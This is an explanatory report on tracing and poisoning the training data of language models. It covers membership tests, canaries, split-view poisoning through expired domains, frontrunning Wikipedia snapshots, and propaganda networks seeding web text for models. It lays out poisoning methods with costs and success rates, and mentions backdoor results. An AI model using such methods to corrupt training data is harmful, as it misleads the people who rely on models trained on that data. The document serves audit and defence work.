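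An auditor testing whether a model can complete a passage should avoid openings that lead into a famous quotation, a legal notice or a standard biography, and should first search the web for other copies of the passage. Even then, a successful completion shows that the model learned the words but doesn't show which site they came from.

A failed completion is much weaker evidence than a successful one. DFRLab couldn't get Llama to reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab took this as a sign that archived pages don't always reach training. That's true, but Llama could also have failed because it trained on the pages without memorizing them.

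### Statistical membership tests

A membership test looks for a weaker trace than word-for-word recall. It usually relies on loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts a text better. If the loss on an article is unusually low, the model may have trained on it. But deciding what counts as unusual is difficult, because a model also predicts simple or conventional writing well.

Researchers often report the accuracy of these tests as AUC, the chance that a test scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Some early studies reported about 0.8, but their training examples came from before a model's cutoff and their comparison texts were newer. A test can separate two such groups by date without detecting training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) show this in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot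 Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* with Wikipedia passages, where the newer ones mention events of 2023. When other researchers drew both groups from the same source, the tests often did little better than guessing.

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether a test that used much more computation would work. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights on text from C4. To test one model, they compared its loss on each text with the losses of 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool. This let them see the loss on each text both with and without training on it.

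With one pass through a normal amount of data, the AUC never reached 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest. Repetition made training texts easier to detect. When a small model was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts that were longer or came late in training were also often easier to identify.

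The most confident results were also often wrong. Half the texts tested were training data, and of the 1,000 that the test rated most likely to be training data, 287 were not. If only 5% of the texts tested had been training data, the same error rates would mean that just 12% of the top-rated texts were training data. The researchers also tried to extract the 713 correctly identified texts from the model. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so a model's failure to complete a text is poor evidence that the text wasn't in its training data.

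Outsiders can't train 128 copies of a commercial model. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) studies the more realistic case of an auditor who has one model and can't train any others. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) proposes a new score based on a model's predictions. It also notes that web text is so repetitive that an article outside the training data may overlap heavily with articles inside it, a problem that no score removes.

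Another approach is to test many texts at once. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a single text leaves a weaker trace as models train on more data with fewer repeats, so recent tests combine evidence from a whole dataset. This suits an institute with 1,000 essays better than a beekeeper with one article, but it still needs a fair comparison group.

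### Mark the text before publishing it

A publisher who plans ahead can create that comparison group at random by using canaries. A canary is a random piece of text placed in a document to test later whether a model trained on that document. Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that adds a random nine-digit number to each article.

Suppose the beekeeper generates 1,000 random codes, picks one by lottery and prints it in her article as the hive's record number. She keeps the other 999 private. After a model comes out, she measures its loss on the same sentence with each of the 1,000 codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on her code, every rank is equally likely. The test statistic is the rank of the published code, and:

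chance of a false positive ≤ k ÷ number of possible codes

Here k is the worst rank she will accept as evidence, and she must choose it in advance. With k = 10, the chance is at most 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%. If her code comes fourth, she can conclude that it probably got into the training data, either from her page or from a copy of it. Some papers express the same result as exposure, which is log₂(number of codes ÷ rank), or about 8 here. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) explains how exposure relates to membership tests.

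Whoever publishes the text should first give the list of codes and the winning code to someone independent, because otherwise they could choose the winner after seeing the results. Testing many models also weakens the evidence. With 20 unrelated models and a 1% false positive rate for each, there is an 18% chance of at least one false positive.

A single canary will probably leave no measurable trace. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied marks that a rights holder repeats across many documents. In BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion weights, they could reliably detect hashes (long strings of random-looking characters) that appeared at least 90 times in the training data. More training data made a mark harder to detect, but the marks remained clearly detectable if the model grew too.

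The institute's FineWeb estimate was 124 surviving essays out of 1,000. At that rate, it would need to mark about 730 essays to get 90 surviving copies of a mark. The mark must also get through cleaning, which can delete a bare line of random characters or a notice that is identical on every page. A short code inside an ordinary sentence has a better chance.

Wei and colleagues also tested a watermark that replaces random letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Readers won't notice, but the substitutions can confuse screen readers and search engines, and a corpus builder can reverse them by standardizing characters. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with less predictable synonyms, which are harder to remove but change the author's wording. Its tests used fine-tuning and further pretraining of finished models, where a text is usually easier to detect than it is in a corpus of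 trillions of tokens.

Copyright traps are invented passages that an author repeats many times in a work for the same purpose. Duplicate removal is a problem for them too, and if the author hides them from readers, the extractor may also discard them. Canaries can also help keep text out of training data. Creators of AI benchmarks put known strings in their test files so that developers can exclude those files, and copying one of these strings onto a page could get the page removed.

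### Controls

Every check needs a control. Marked text already has one, the codes that the author didn't publish. For a corpus search, the control can be a sentence from an unpublished draft, which should return no matches. A completion or membership test should be compared against similar text by the same author that never went online and, ideally, against an older model whose training cutoff came before publication.

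Comparing a new model with an older one is not enough by itself, because a new model usually predicts everything better. Suppose the old model's average loss is 3.0 on both the beekeeper's published articles and her unpublished ones, and the new model's is 2.6 on the published articles and 2.7 on the unpublished ones. General progress accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 improvement on the published articles, so only the remaining 0.1 could come from publication.

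Zhang, Das and colleagues object to using unpublished drafts as controls in a lawsuit. Drafts can differ from finished articles, and other people quote and discuss an article once it is published, so a model may predict it better even without having trained on the original. The beekeeper can avoid the first problem by finishing 40 articles and publishing 20 chosen at random. The second problem matters less to her than to a court, since she may not mind whether her facts reached the model through her own page or someone else's.

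### Closed models and disclosure

Outsiders don't have access to a closed model's training corpus or, usually, its base model. Most commercial services don't report the model's loss on user-supplied text, which rules out most membership tests and the ranking of canaries. Nobody outside the company can show that a particular page was not in the training data.

A weaker version of the canary test needs only the model's answers. The beekeeper could name twenty hives on her site, picking each name at random from four candidates. With web search switched off, she would ask the model to choose the right name for each hive from its four candidates. A model that guessed would get about five right on average, and ten or more only 1.4% of the time. A high score would be strong evidence that the model had trained on her page, but a model could easily train on the page once and still score only five.

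Official disclosures can narrow the possibilities. The European Commission's template for training-data summaries asks developers to name their crawlers, the period of crawling and the large public datasets they used. It also asks for the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content taken, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains. A national newspaper could appear on such a list, but a small blog probably wouldn't, even if the developer had crawled it. Filtering may also have removed most of a listed domain's pages. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post only a high-level summary of their datasets, which doesn't show whether a particular page was included.

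Naming a public dataset can be more useful than naming domains, as long as the developer identifies the version. If a summary names a particular release of FineWeb, anyone can search that release for the text. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra doesn't specify which Common Crawl archives the company used, so readers don't know which ones to search.

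## Expired domains and Wikipedia edits timed to snapshots

Someone who publishes a page on the open web usually can't know whether a corpus will include it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two situations in which an outsider could be much surer. One is when a dataset points to web addresses that have since changed hands, and the other is when a dataset takes its text from a copy of Wikipedia made at a predictable time. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

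### Image datasets that contain only addresses

Several large image datasets are lists of captioned web addresses rather than the images themselves. Anyone who wants the images runs a program that downloads them from the original sites. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses. Dataset builders share addresses because hosting the images would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems.

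The pictures that the list links to may change after it is published. People lease domain names for short terms, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The new owner then decides what the server returns for every old address on that domain, but can't change the captions, which are part of the fixed list. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this weakness split-view poisoning, because the dataset's builders and its later users see different content.

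The team measured how much of each dataset pointed to expired domains, and how much of it $1,000 would buy:

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | At least 0.17% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | At least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |

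Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its builders spent collecting image addresses.

The paper's best-known result is that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M would have cost no more than $60 a year. That share is about 41,000 images in the first dataset and 75,000 in the second. To test the effect of a smaller number, the team replaced images in its own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures with captions. With 1,000 images replaced for each target picture, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model put 60% of the target pictures in the wrong category. In a second test, the filter that the image generator Stable Diffusion uses to block sexual content flagged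 about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures. The $60 figure doesn't apply to these attacks, because the 1,000 images had to have suitable captions. The team allowed up to $1,000 for each set of domains.

### A test that changed nobody's data

An expired domain matters only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they did, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, which is roughly what a downloader would have got if nobody had bought the domain. Each home page explained the study and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked.

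The servers received about 15 million requests a month, many from ordinary crawlers and other visitors. To exclude these, the team counted a download only if a single network address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the team's domains, including images from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. By this strict measure, people downloaded the datasets more than 800 times in six months. A hostile owner could have altered the images from those domains in any of these downloads.

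The team also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In CC3M, an older dataset for which they had the original pictures, they found one domain that had changed hands and begun serving different images. A speculator had bought it, and the server returned an advert for every request. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but they checked only a few thousand of its domains with changed images.

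### Hashes and their cost

The proposed fix is to publish a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. It is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. The downloader calculates the hash of each file it receives and discards the file if the hash doesn't match the published one.

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six (CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) then added hashes. The team also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the team's domains. But hashes protect only people who check them, and most of the programs used to download two older datasets that already had hashes, PubFig and FaceScrub, did not check them.

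Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data, because site owners resize, crop and re-encode pictures for harmless reasons. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, so a downloader that rejected every mismatch would lose almost two-thirds of the pictures that remained. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional. COYO-700M uses a hash that tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design an image to match it.

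The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where ordinary integrity checks are missing, and so doesn't reveal a fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and from three more that came out after the first version of their paper. Both points seem right. The fix was well known and easy to publish, but dataset builders had a reason not to require it. Someone auditing an image dataset in 2026 still has to check whether that release includes hashes of the images and whether the developer's download program verified them.

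### When a snapshot keeps a bad edit

Developers who train language models on Wikipedia mostly use snapshots, complete copies that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes for download. Suppose a vandal changes the dose of a mite treatment in an article about bees, and an editor restores the correct figure 20 minutes later. Readers are unlikely to see the wrong dose, but if the foundation's software copied the article during those 20 minutes, the wrong dose stays in that snapshot permanently.

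A snapshot would rarely capture a bad edit by chance. Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could predict roughly when the software would copy a given article and make a bad edit shortly beforehand, which they call frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but combined the records of past snapshots with 18 months of public edit history, from January 2021 to June 2022, to see how long editors took to undo changes. Editors undid about half of these edits within five minutes, but about a third stayed up for more than an hour.

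From these figures, the team estimated that a malicious editor who made one attempt on each English Wikipedia article could have got bad edits into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of them.

Tampering with every article would never work in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks vandals, and the estimate ignores both. The team also chose the best timing with hindsight. But it made cautious assumptions about how accurately an outsider could predict when an article would be copied, and it allowed only one attempt per article. The estimate covers only edits that editors eventually undid. A subtle falsehood that nobody notices will enter the next snapshot whenever someone adds it, so better-timed snapshots can't keep it out.

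The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages. The share ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of the 35 editions, 22 were easier to tamper with than the English one, mainly because copying a smaller edition takes less time and varies less between snapshots. Some of the larger editions, including Spanish and Italian, were about as exposed as English. The very low shares for a few small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, may come from the method, which gives more conservative estimates when articles change less often. These figures are also less certain because the team identified undone edits by searching for certain words in editors' comments, and none of its members was an active editor in any language.

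An edit preserved in a snapshot can stay in use for years. Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia was 32 months old when the model came out, so it could have included vandalism that editors had removed from the live site long before. One bad article may have little effect, though, since Wikipedia was a tiny part of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture.

### Random order, a waiting period and the changes of 2026

Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to protect snapshots, one of which is for Wikimedia to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, a bad edit would be live when the software copied the article only about one time in ten (2.5 ÷ 24), assuming the vandal doesn't keep restoring it.

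The second proposal is for Wikimedia to copy an article, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would reduce the share of bad edits that stay in the snapshot from 50% to 10%. Neither proposal helps much with articles that few people watch.

The team told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged it. The snapshots have since changed, but apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, Wikimedia (2026) decided to publish a new set of XML files, a structured format for the articles' source text, alongside the old ones. It also stopped the mid-month snapshots, leaving one a month. The engineers' task description, Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, gives reliable service as the purpose of the new system. Neither document mentions poisoning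 or the two proposed defenses, random order and a waiting period.

Monthly snapshots give a vandal fewer chances, but they also leave a bad edit in the newest copy for longer. The move to the new system is only partial. A copy of Wikimedia's downloads page on a university server marks the old XML files as deprecated, meaning that users should switch to the new ones. But a Wikimedia engineer said in January that this applied to two kinds of file and that there was no plan to retire the old system's file of current articles, so developers can keep using it.

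Corpus builders could get much the same effect as the proposed waiting period without Wikimedia having to act. Wikipedia's edit history is public, so a builder could take a snapshot that is a few weeks old and remove any edits that editors have since undone, though the text would be slightly older.

### Why a lapsed domain can't rewrite a text corpus

Split-view poisoning works only if users fetch the content again after the dataset is published. Common Crawl stores a copy of each page when it visits, and corpora such as FineWeb contain the extracted text. If the beekeeper lets her domain lapse in 2027, the new owner can put up anything, but can't alter a capture from 2026 or any corpus that already includes it. The $60 estimate therefore doesn't measure the cost of getting text into a language model. A text dataset distributed only as a list of addresses would have the same weakness as LAION-400M.

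The new owner can still affect later crawls. Other sites may keep linking to the domain for years, and its harmonic centrality, a score that helps decide how many pages Common Crawl takes from a domain, depends on those links regardless of who owns it. A bought domain may therefore get more of the crawl than a new blog would, at least until the old links disappear. It may also escape blocklists if the old site had a good reputation. The advantage mostly ends at quality filtering, because quality classifiers score only the text of a page.

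Carlini and colleagues found no simple fix for Common Crawl, because there is no trusted copy of the web to compare new pages with, and a page can legitimately change completely from one month to the next. They suggest trusting content only if it appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control more of them. This would also exclude most original essays, which appear on only one site.

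### News sites that came back under new owners

The revival of old domains is well documented, though the usual motive is advertising income. Twin Cities Business' *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* traced several former American news sites to one owner. One was the site of the Missoula Independent, once Montana's largest weekly paper, which its publisher shut down in 2018. The revived site kept a few old articles on local politics and culture, but its newest posts listed the height, weight, net worth and birthdays of social media personalities.

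The Clayton County Register, an Iowa newspaper, merged with another paper in 2020 and moved to a new web address. According to AI News' *How a small Iowa newspaper's website became an AI-generated clickbait factory* (2024), the old address still carried the paper's name but published what appeared to be machine-generated articles about share prices. It isn't clear how the paper lost the domain.

The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) closed in 2015 and came back in July 2024. 404 Media's *A beloved tech blog TUAW is now publishing AI articles* reports that the new owners published apparently AI-generated articles under the name of a former writer, Christina Warren, with a generated photograph in place of hers. They also rebuilt the site's archive by running the old articles through a summarizing program. The domain apparently hadn't expired, since Tedium (2024), citing the technology site Engadget,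 says that Yahoo had quietly sold it.

Such a site can put two versions of the same article into Common Crawl, the original from before 2015 and the rewritten one from 2024. A summary usually differs too much from its original for MinHash to match them, so a corpus could keep both. If MinHash did match them, Olmo 3's rule of keeping the most recent copy would select the rewritten version. An auditor who counts documents by domain would also attribute the new owner's text to the old newsroom, so it is useful to check capture dates as well as domain names.

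The practice has grown as text has become cheap to generate. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) describes an operation with more than 200 sites, many of them on expired domains. One domain had belonged to a financial blogger who died. The operators instructed a language model to put strong emotion, such as fear or anger, into every paragraph. Gilit Saporta of DoubleVerify, a company that checks online advertising, told Axios that old domains let scammers profit from a site's existing history and traffic. A classifier that favours explanations might give text written to those instructions a low score but pass plain articles about share prices.

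Search engines have acted against this more directly than corpus builders have. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "expired domain abuse", buying an expired domain mainly to manipulate search rankings with content of little value to users. Google's example is a former medical site that now carries poor-quality casino pages. Google still allows new, original sites on old domains. A second rule covers "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Offending sites can rank lower or disappear from results, and owners can ask Google to reconsider penalties imposed by its staff. About twelve weeks later, Google added expired domains to its public spam report form, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired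 Domains Abuse* (2024).

These rules reduce the income from a revived site and make a chatbot that uses Google's results less likely to find it. They don't remove the site from the web, and Common Crawl doesn't apply them. They prohibit reviving a site only when the main purpose is to manipulate search rankings, so reviving one only to reach training data might not break them. The rules haven't ended the practice, since the operation that Axios described came to light two years after they took effect, though they may have reduced it.

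Carlini and colleagues looked for suspicious images by checking when a domain had last changed owners. Corpus builders could do the same for text and give extra scrutiny to pages captured after the change. A simpler precaution is for writers who stop updating a site to keep paying for the domain, or arrange for someone else to, so that nobody else can publish under the old name.

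## Content farms and propaganda sites

Revived newspaper domains are a small part of the supply of machine-written news. Content farms are sites that publish large amounts of cheap text with little or no editing, usually to earn money from adverts. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The number was growing by 300 to 500 a month. NewsGuard lists a site if it publishes a substantial amount of AI-written text, does not clearly disclose this, and looks as though people wrote it. AI-detection software from Pangram Labs finds candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts remove false positives.

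The true number is probably much higher. Jordaan (2026), in *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 such sites in French alone. Some farms also close, such as Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI-written articles. It stopped publishing in September 2026 after an investigation by the technology site Futurism, according to Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*. Any pages that Common Crawl had already captured are still in its archive.

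### How much of the crawl is machine-written

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that about 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive were AI-generated or AI-edited, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of clean text. The team sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls going back to January 2019. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

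Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing, so the team measured both errors. It treated pages from before 2022 as a control, since very few of them could contain AI text. The main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. On test sets that were new to it, it caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English texts but only 36% of AI-generated texts in other languages. With one detector, the correction would be:

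true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The team's own method added a second detector for English pages and let the false alarm rate vary with a page's language, length and type of site.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same detector on 10,000 English pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10%, compared with the other study's estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages. According to Pew Research Center's accompanying methodology, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT and agreed with Pangram's commercial model on 96% of pages.

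Pew didn't correct its figure for detector errors, but this explains little of the gap. Correcting for a 1% false alarm rate and a 72% detection rate raises the figure from 10% to about 13%. Pew also chose its own cutoff for the detector's scores and used Common Crawl's cluttered plain-text version of each page. Either choice could have caused it to miss some AI text, though neither study shows how much. Both studies found far more AI text on .com sites than on .edu and .gov sites.

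Estimates of AI-generated text are higher for new pages than for the web as a whole, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. In Pew's July 2026 sample, the detector flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10–15% of pages in a typical crawl carry a date. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated, about the same as a year before. Graphite suggests that growth stopped because such articles do badly in search. The AI-generated share of the whole crawl can still rise as new pages gradually replace old ones.

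Known news farms supply very little of this AI text, which made up about 24% of the pages with enough text in the August crawl, or roughly 300 million pages. If each of NewsGuard's 3,006 sites contributed 62 pages, the average for a domain in June, together they would account for less than 0.1% of that total. The rest must come mostly from sites that would not usually be called content farms. AI text was most common on the least connected 90% of domains, which are largely small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. It made up 27.5% of pages there, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred best-connected domains.

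### What cheap text buys

At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, a 1,000-token article costs a fifth of a cent to generate, and a million articles cost $2,000. A content farm can therefore profit from very few advert views per article, and any effect on training data may be accidental.

Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each domain, so publishing a million articles won't produce a million captures. If it takes the average of 62 pages from each, a domain with 100,000 articles gets no more captures than one with 500. Opening more domains helps, but new domains have few links, and domains with few links tend to get fewer captures. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports medians between 9 and 28 pages per domain in its two least connected groups.

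After a crawl, generated text is more likely than copied text to survive filtering, because a model can word the same claim in many ways and so avoid near-duplicate removal. Quality classifiers may not exclude it either. DCLM's classifier, for example, was trained partly on machine-written answers, so it may well give high scores to fluent AI explanations. Neither the Pew study nor *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* followed pages through a corpus's filters, so the share of AI text in finished corpora could be higher or lower than in the crawl.

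Propaganda operations generate text too. NewsGuard links 358 of the farms on its list to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation whose sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe. CopyCop, a Russian network known for using language models to write its articles, added Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili in 2025, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025). Russian state media also amplified a false claim from a farm called CitizenWatchReport that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine.

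### The Pravda network

The best-documented propaganda network mostly copies other people's text. In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French government service that counters foreign information operations, exposed a group of pro-Russian sites that it named Portal Kombat. Some of these sites targeted European countries under the name Pravda, Russian for "truth". A year later, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, published *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The report listed 182 domains and subdomains belonging to the Pravda network, which together made up 97 distinct sites.

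Sources give different starting dates for the Pravda network because they count different things. The Pravda-branded sites date from 2023, but *Link by link* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, dates the wider network to 2014. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* identifies crimea-news.com as the network's first version. The network expanded quickly in late 2024. According to DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), a site aimed at the United States appeared the day before the 2024 presidential election, and sites about Trump, Macron, the EU and NATO followed four days later.

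The Pravda network republishes and translates Russian news and social media posts. DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* found that 136,000 of more than 3.7 million articles cited the state news agency TASS as a source, 99,000 cited RIA Novosti and 54,000 cited RT. Most of the rest probably came from the messaging service Telegram. CEDMO, a Central European research network, studied 4.3 million Pravda network articles and found that Telegram supplied as much as 75% of the material.

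The most quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles, is a projection from a sample. American Sunlight Project counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours each in January and February 2025, then projected the average of 213.4 per site to all 97 sites and a full year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* misread the result as the number of articles published in 2024.

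The projection is also very uncertain. One Serbian-language site published 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the estimate falls to about 2 million. But the group thinks its estimate is too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites, including one aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The American Sunlight Project's announcement of the report gives a more cautious figure of "at least 3 million" a year.

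A better figure for 2024 is about 6,000 articles a day, or 2.2 million over the year. It comes from *Hundreds of English-language websites link to pro-Kremlin propaganda*, which also reports up to 23,000 a day in May 2025 and credits researchers who track the network. Pulse-Z, an online magazine, credits both numbers to ISD, but ISD's *Link by link* doesn't include them. The lower figure for 2024 fits the other counts better, because if the network had published 3.6 million articles that year, only about 100,000 of DFRLab's total of 3.7 million would be left for all other years.

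### Did its operators have language models in mind?

The American Sunlight Project coined the term "LLM grooming" for placing text online so that language models will absorb it and repeat its narratives. It believes the Pravda network may have been built for this purpose, mainly because the sites seem so badly designed for people. When the group examined the sites, they had no search function, their pages often stopped scrolling, and photos and videos overlapped. Automatic translation had turned BRICS, a group of countries, into "BRIKS".

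The sites also had few visitors. In December 2024, the US site had 955 visits, which lasted 29 seconds on average. The median subscriber count across 67 of the network's Telegram channels was eight. Yet VIGINUM had found that the operators optimised the sites for search engines. The group also points out that the Pravda sites appeared a few months after ChatGPT.

This is good evidence that the operators don't rely on people visiting the sites directly, but weaker evidence that they were thinking of language models. Search engines also read pages automatically, and a network that appears in search results can reach journalists and bloggers without having regular visitors. The poor design could also mean that nobody spent money on the sites. The American Sunlight Project itself offers two other explanations, which could both be true. The operators may want to saturate the web with their claims,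 or to make people see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes claims more believable. The wider network had been republishing pro-Russian news for years before ChatGPT, so the timing doesn't show whether the operators had language models in mind.

### From 37 pages to 40,000

In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab checked whether Common Crawl had captured text from the Pravda network and other state-linked publishers. Where possible, it also ran completion tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, to see whether the model had learned the text.

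| Publisher | What Common Crawl held | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network, English site | 37 pages by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| RT, one article from January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost verbatim |
| Reliable Russian News | Nearly 10,000 captures | Nothing reproduced |
| Glassbridge, ordinary pages | No article text in the pages checked | Nothing reproduced |
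| Glassbridge, press releases | Readable text | One reproduced almost verbatim |

Pravda captures have risen sharply, but the total is still small. Twelve monthly crawls hold about 25 billion captures, so 40,000 Pravda captures would be fewer than two in a million. At its January 2025 pace, the network's US site would publish 40,000 articles in 23 days. DFRLab found that the English site's sitemap grew much faster than the number of its pages in the archive.

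DFRLab attributes the captures partly to the site's robots.txt file and sitemap, and suggests that Common Crawl's software began to rate the domain more highly in late 2024. Links from other sites are a plausible explanation for the higher rating. ISD found 919 sites outside the network that linked to a Pravda article between July 2024 and July 2025. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites. Of those pages, 81% treated the Pravda article as credible, and only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. Harmonic centrality doesn't depend on why one site links to another, so a fact-checker's link to a false story can also raise the domain's rank.

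By June 2024 the network had also begun moving its sites from separate domains to subdomains of news-pravda.com. Common Crawl ranks whole domains, so a link to the French or Korean site now helps the English one. But the move makes the network easier to exclude, since one blocklist entry covers most of it.

### Why some text left a trace

The RT article repeated a false Kremlin claim about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks Llama could complete the article because Common Crawl had captured it so often. That fits the research on memorization, which finds that repetition of the same passage matters most. A lack of repetition may also explain why Llama failed with Reliable Russian News, a site run by Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. The site's ten thousand captures could include only a few copies of any one article. Meta may also have filtered the site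 out.

Llama may have learned the RT article from a copy on another site. DFRLab also doesn't say how many other RT articles it tried, so this one success doesn't show how much of RT's output the model memorized.

Glassbridge, which Google's threat researchers described in 2024, is a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names. Its sites load articles with a script, so the archive contains only empty page frames. But the sites also carry paid press releases, which the server sends as ordinary HTML. One release announced a documentary about the Iraq War by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, timed to coincide with a US-hosted summit on democracy in March 2023. Llama reproduced this release almost verbatim. The model could also give the correct phone numbers and web addresses for firms named in other releases.

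Again, Llama may have seen these texts elsewhere. Press releases go out to many sites at once, and DFRLab's illustration of the CGTN release credits PR Newswire, a large distribution service. In these results, a page's format mattered more to its chances of reaching a corpus than who was behind it.

### What the audit doesn't prove

DFRLab concludes that "LLM training data has already been compromised" and that the Pravda text in Common Crawl will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. The first claim is reasonable if it means that at least one large model trained on some state propaganda. The second goes well beyond the evidence, since DFRLab itself says that captured text may never be used in training, that Meta filters its data, and that Llama's cutoff came before the network published most of its articles. The audit shows that Common Crawl captured Pravda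 text, but not that any model trained on that text or that it changed a model's answers.

As a rough estimate, if the captures survived at the same rates as average English pages, FineWeb's pipeline would keep about 12,000 of the 40,000 and DCLM's about 280. The network copies heavily, so near-duplicate removal would probably reduce both numbers, although it wouldn't match translations of the same article. DFRLab also cites the 250-document backdoor result, but that result doesn't apply to a subject like Ukraine, because the web has so much other writing about it.

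DFRLab also says that the only fix for a model trained on harmful text is to retrain it completely. Complete retraining may be necessary to remove every trace of the text from the weights, but changing the model's answers is easier. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning removed most of the preference that planted text had created.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains that he associated with the network. He found almost 2 million matching documents for 2024 alone, and 21,998 in the high-quality part of NVIDIA's Nemotron corpus. That is 30 per million documents, compared with 2 per million in the low-quality part.

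These counts probably include ordinary newspapers. Brandizzi found 879,992 documents for 2020, before the Pravda-branded sites existed. About two-thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia each have an established newspaper with Pravda in its name. Real newspapers would also help explain why the documents were more common in the high-quality part of Nemotron. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. His language analysis excluded English, so it can't be compared directly with DFRLab's count.

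### Links on Wikipedia

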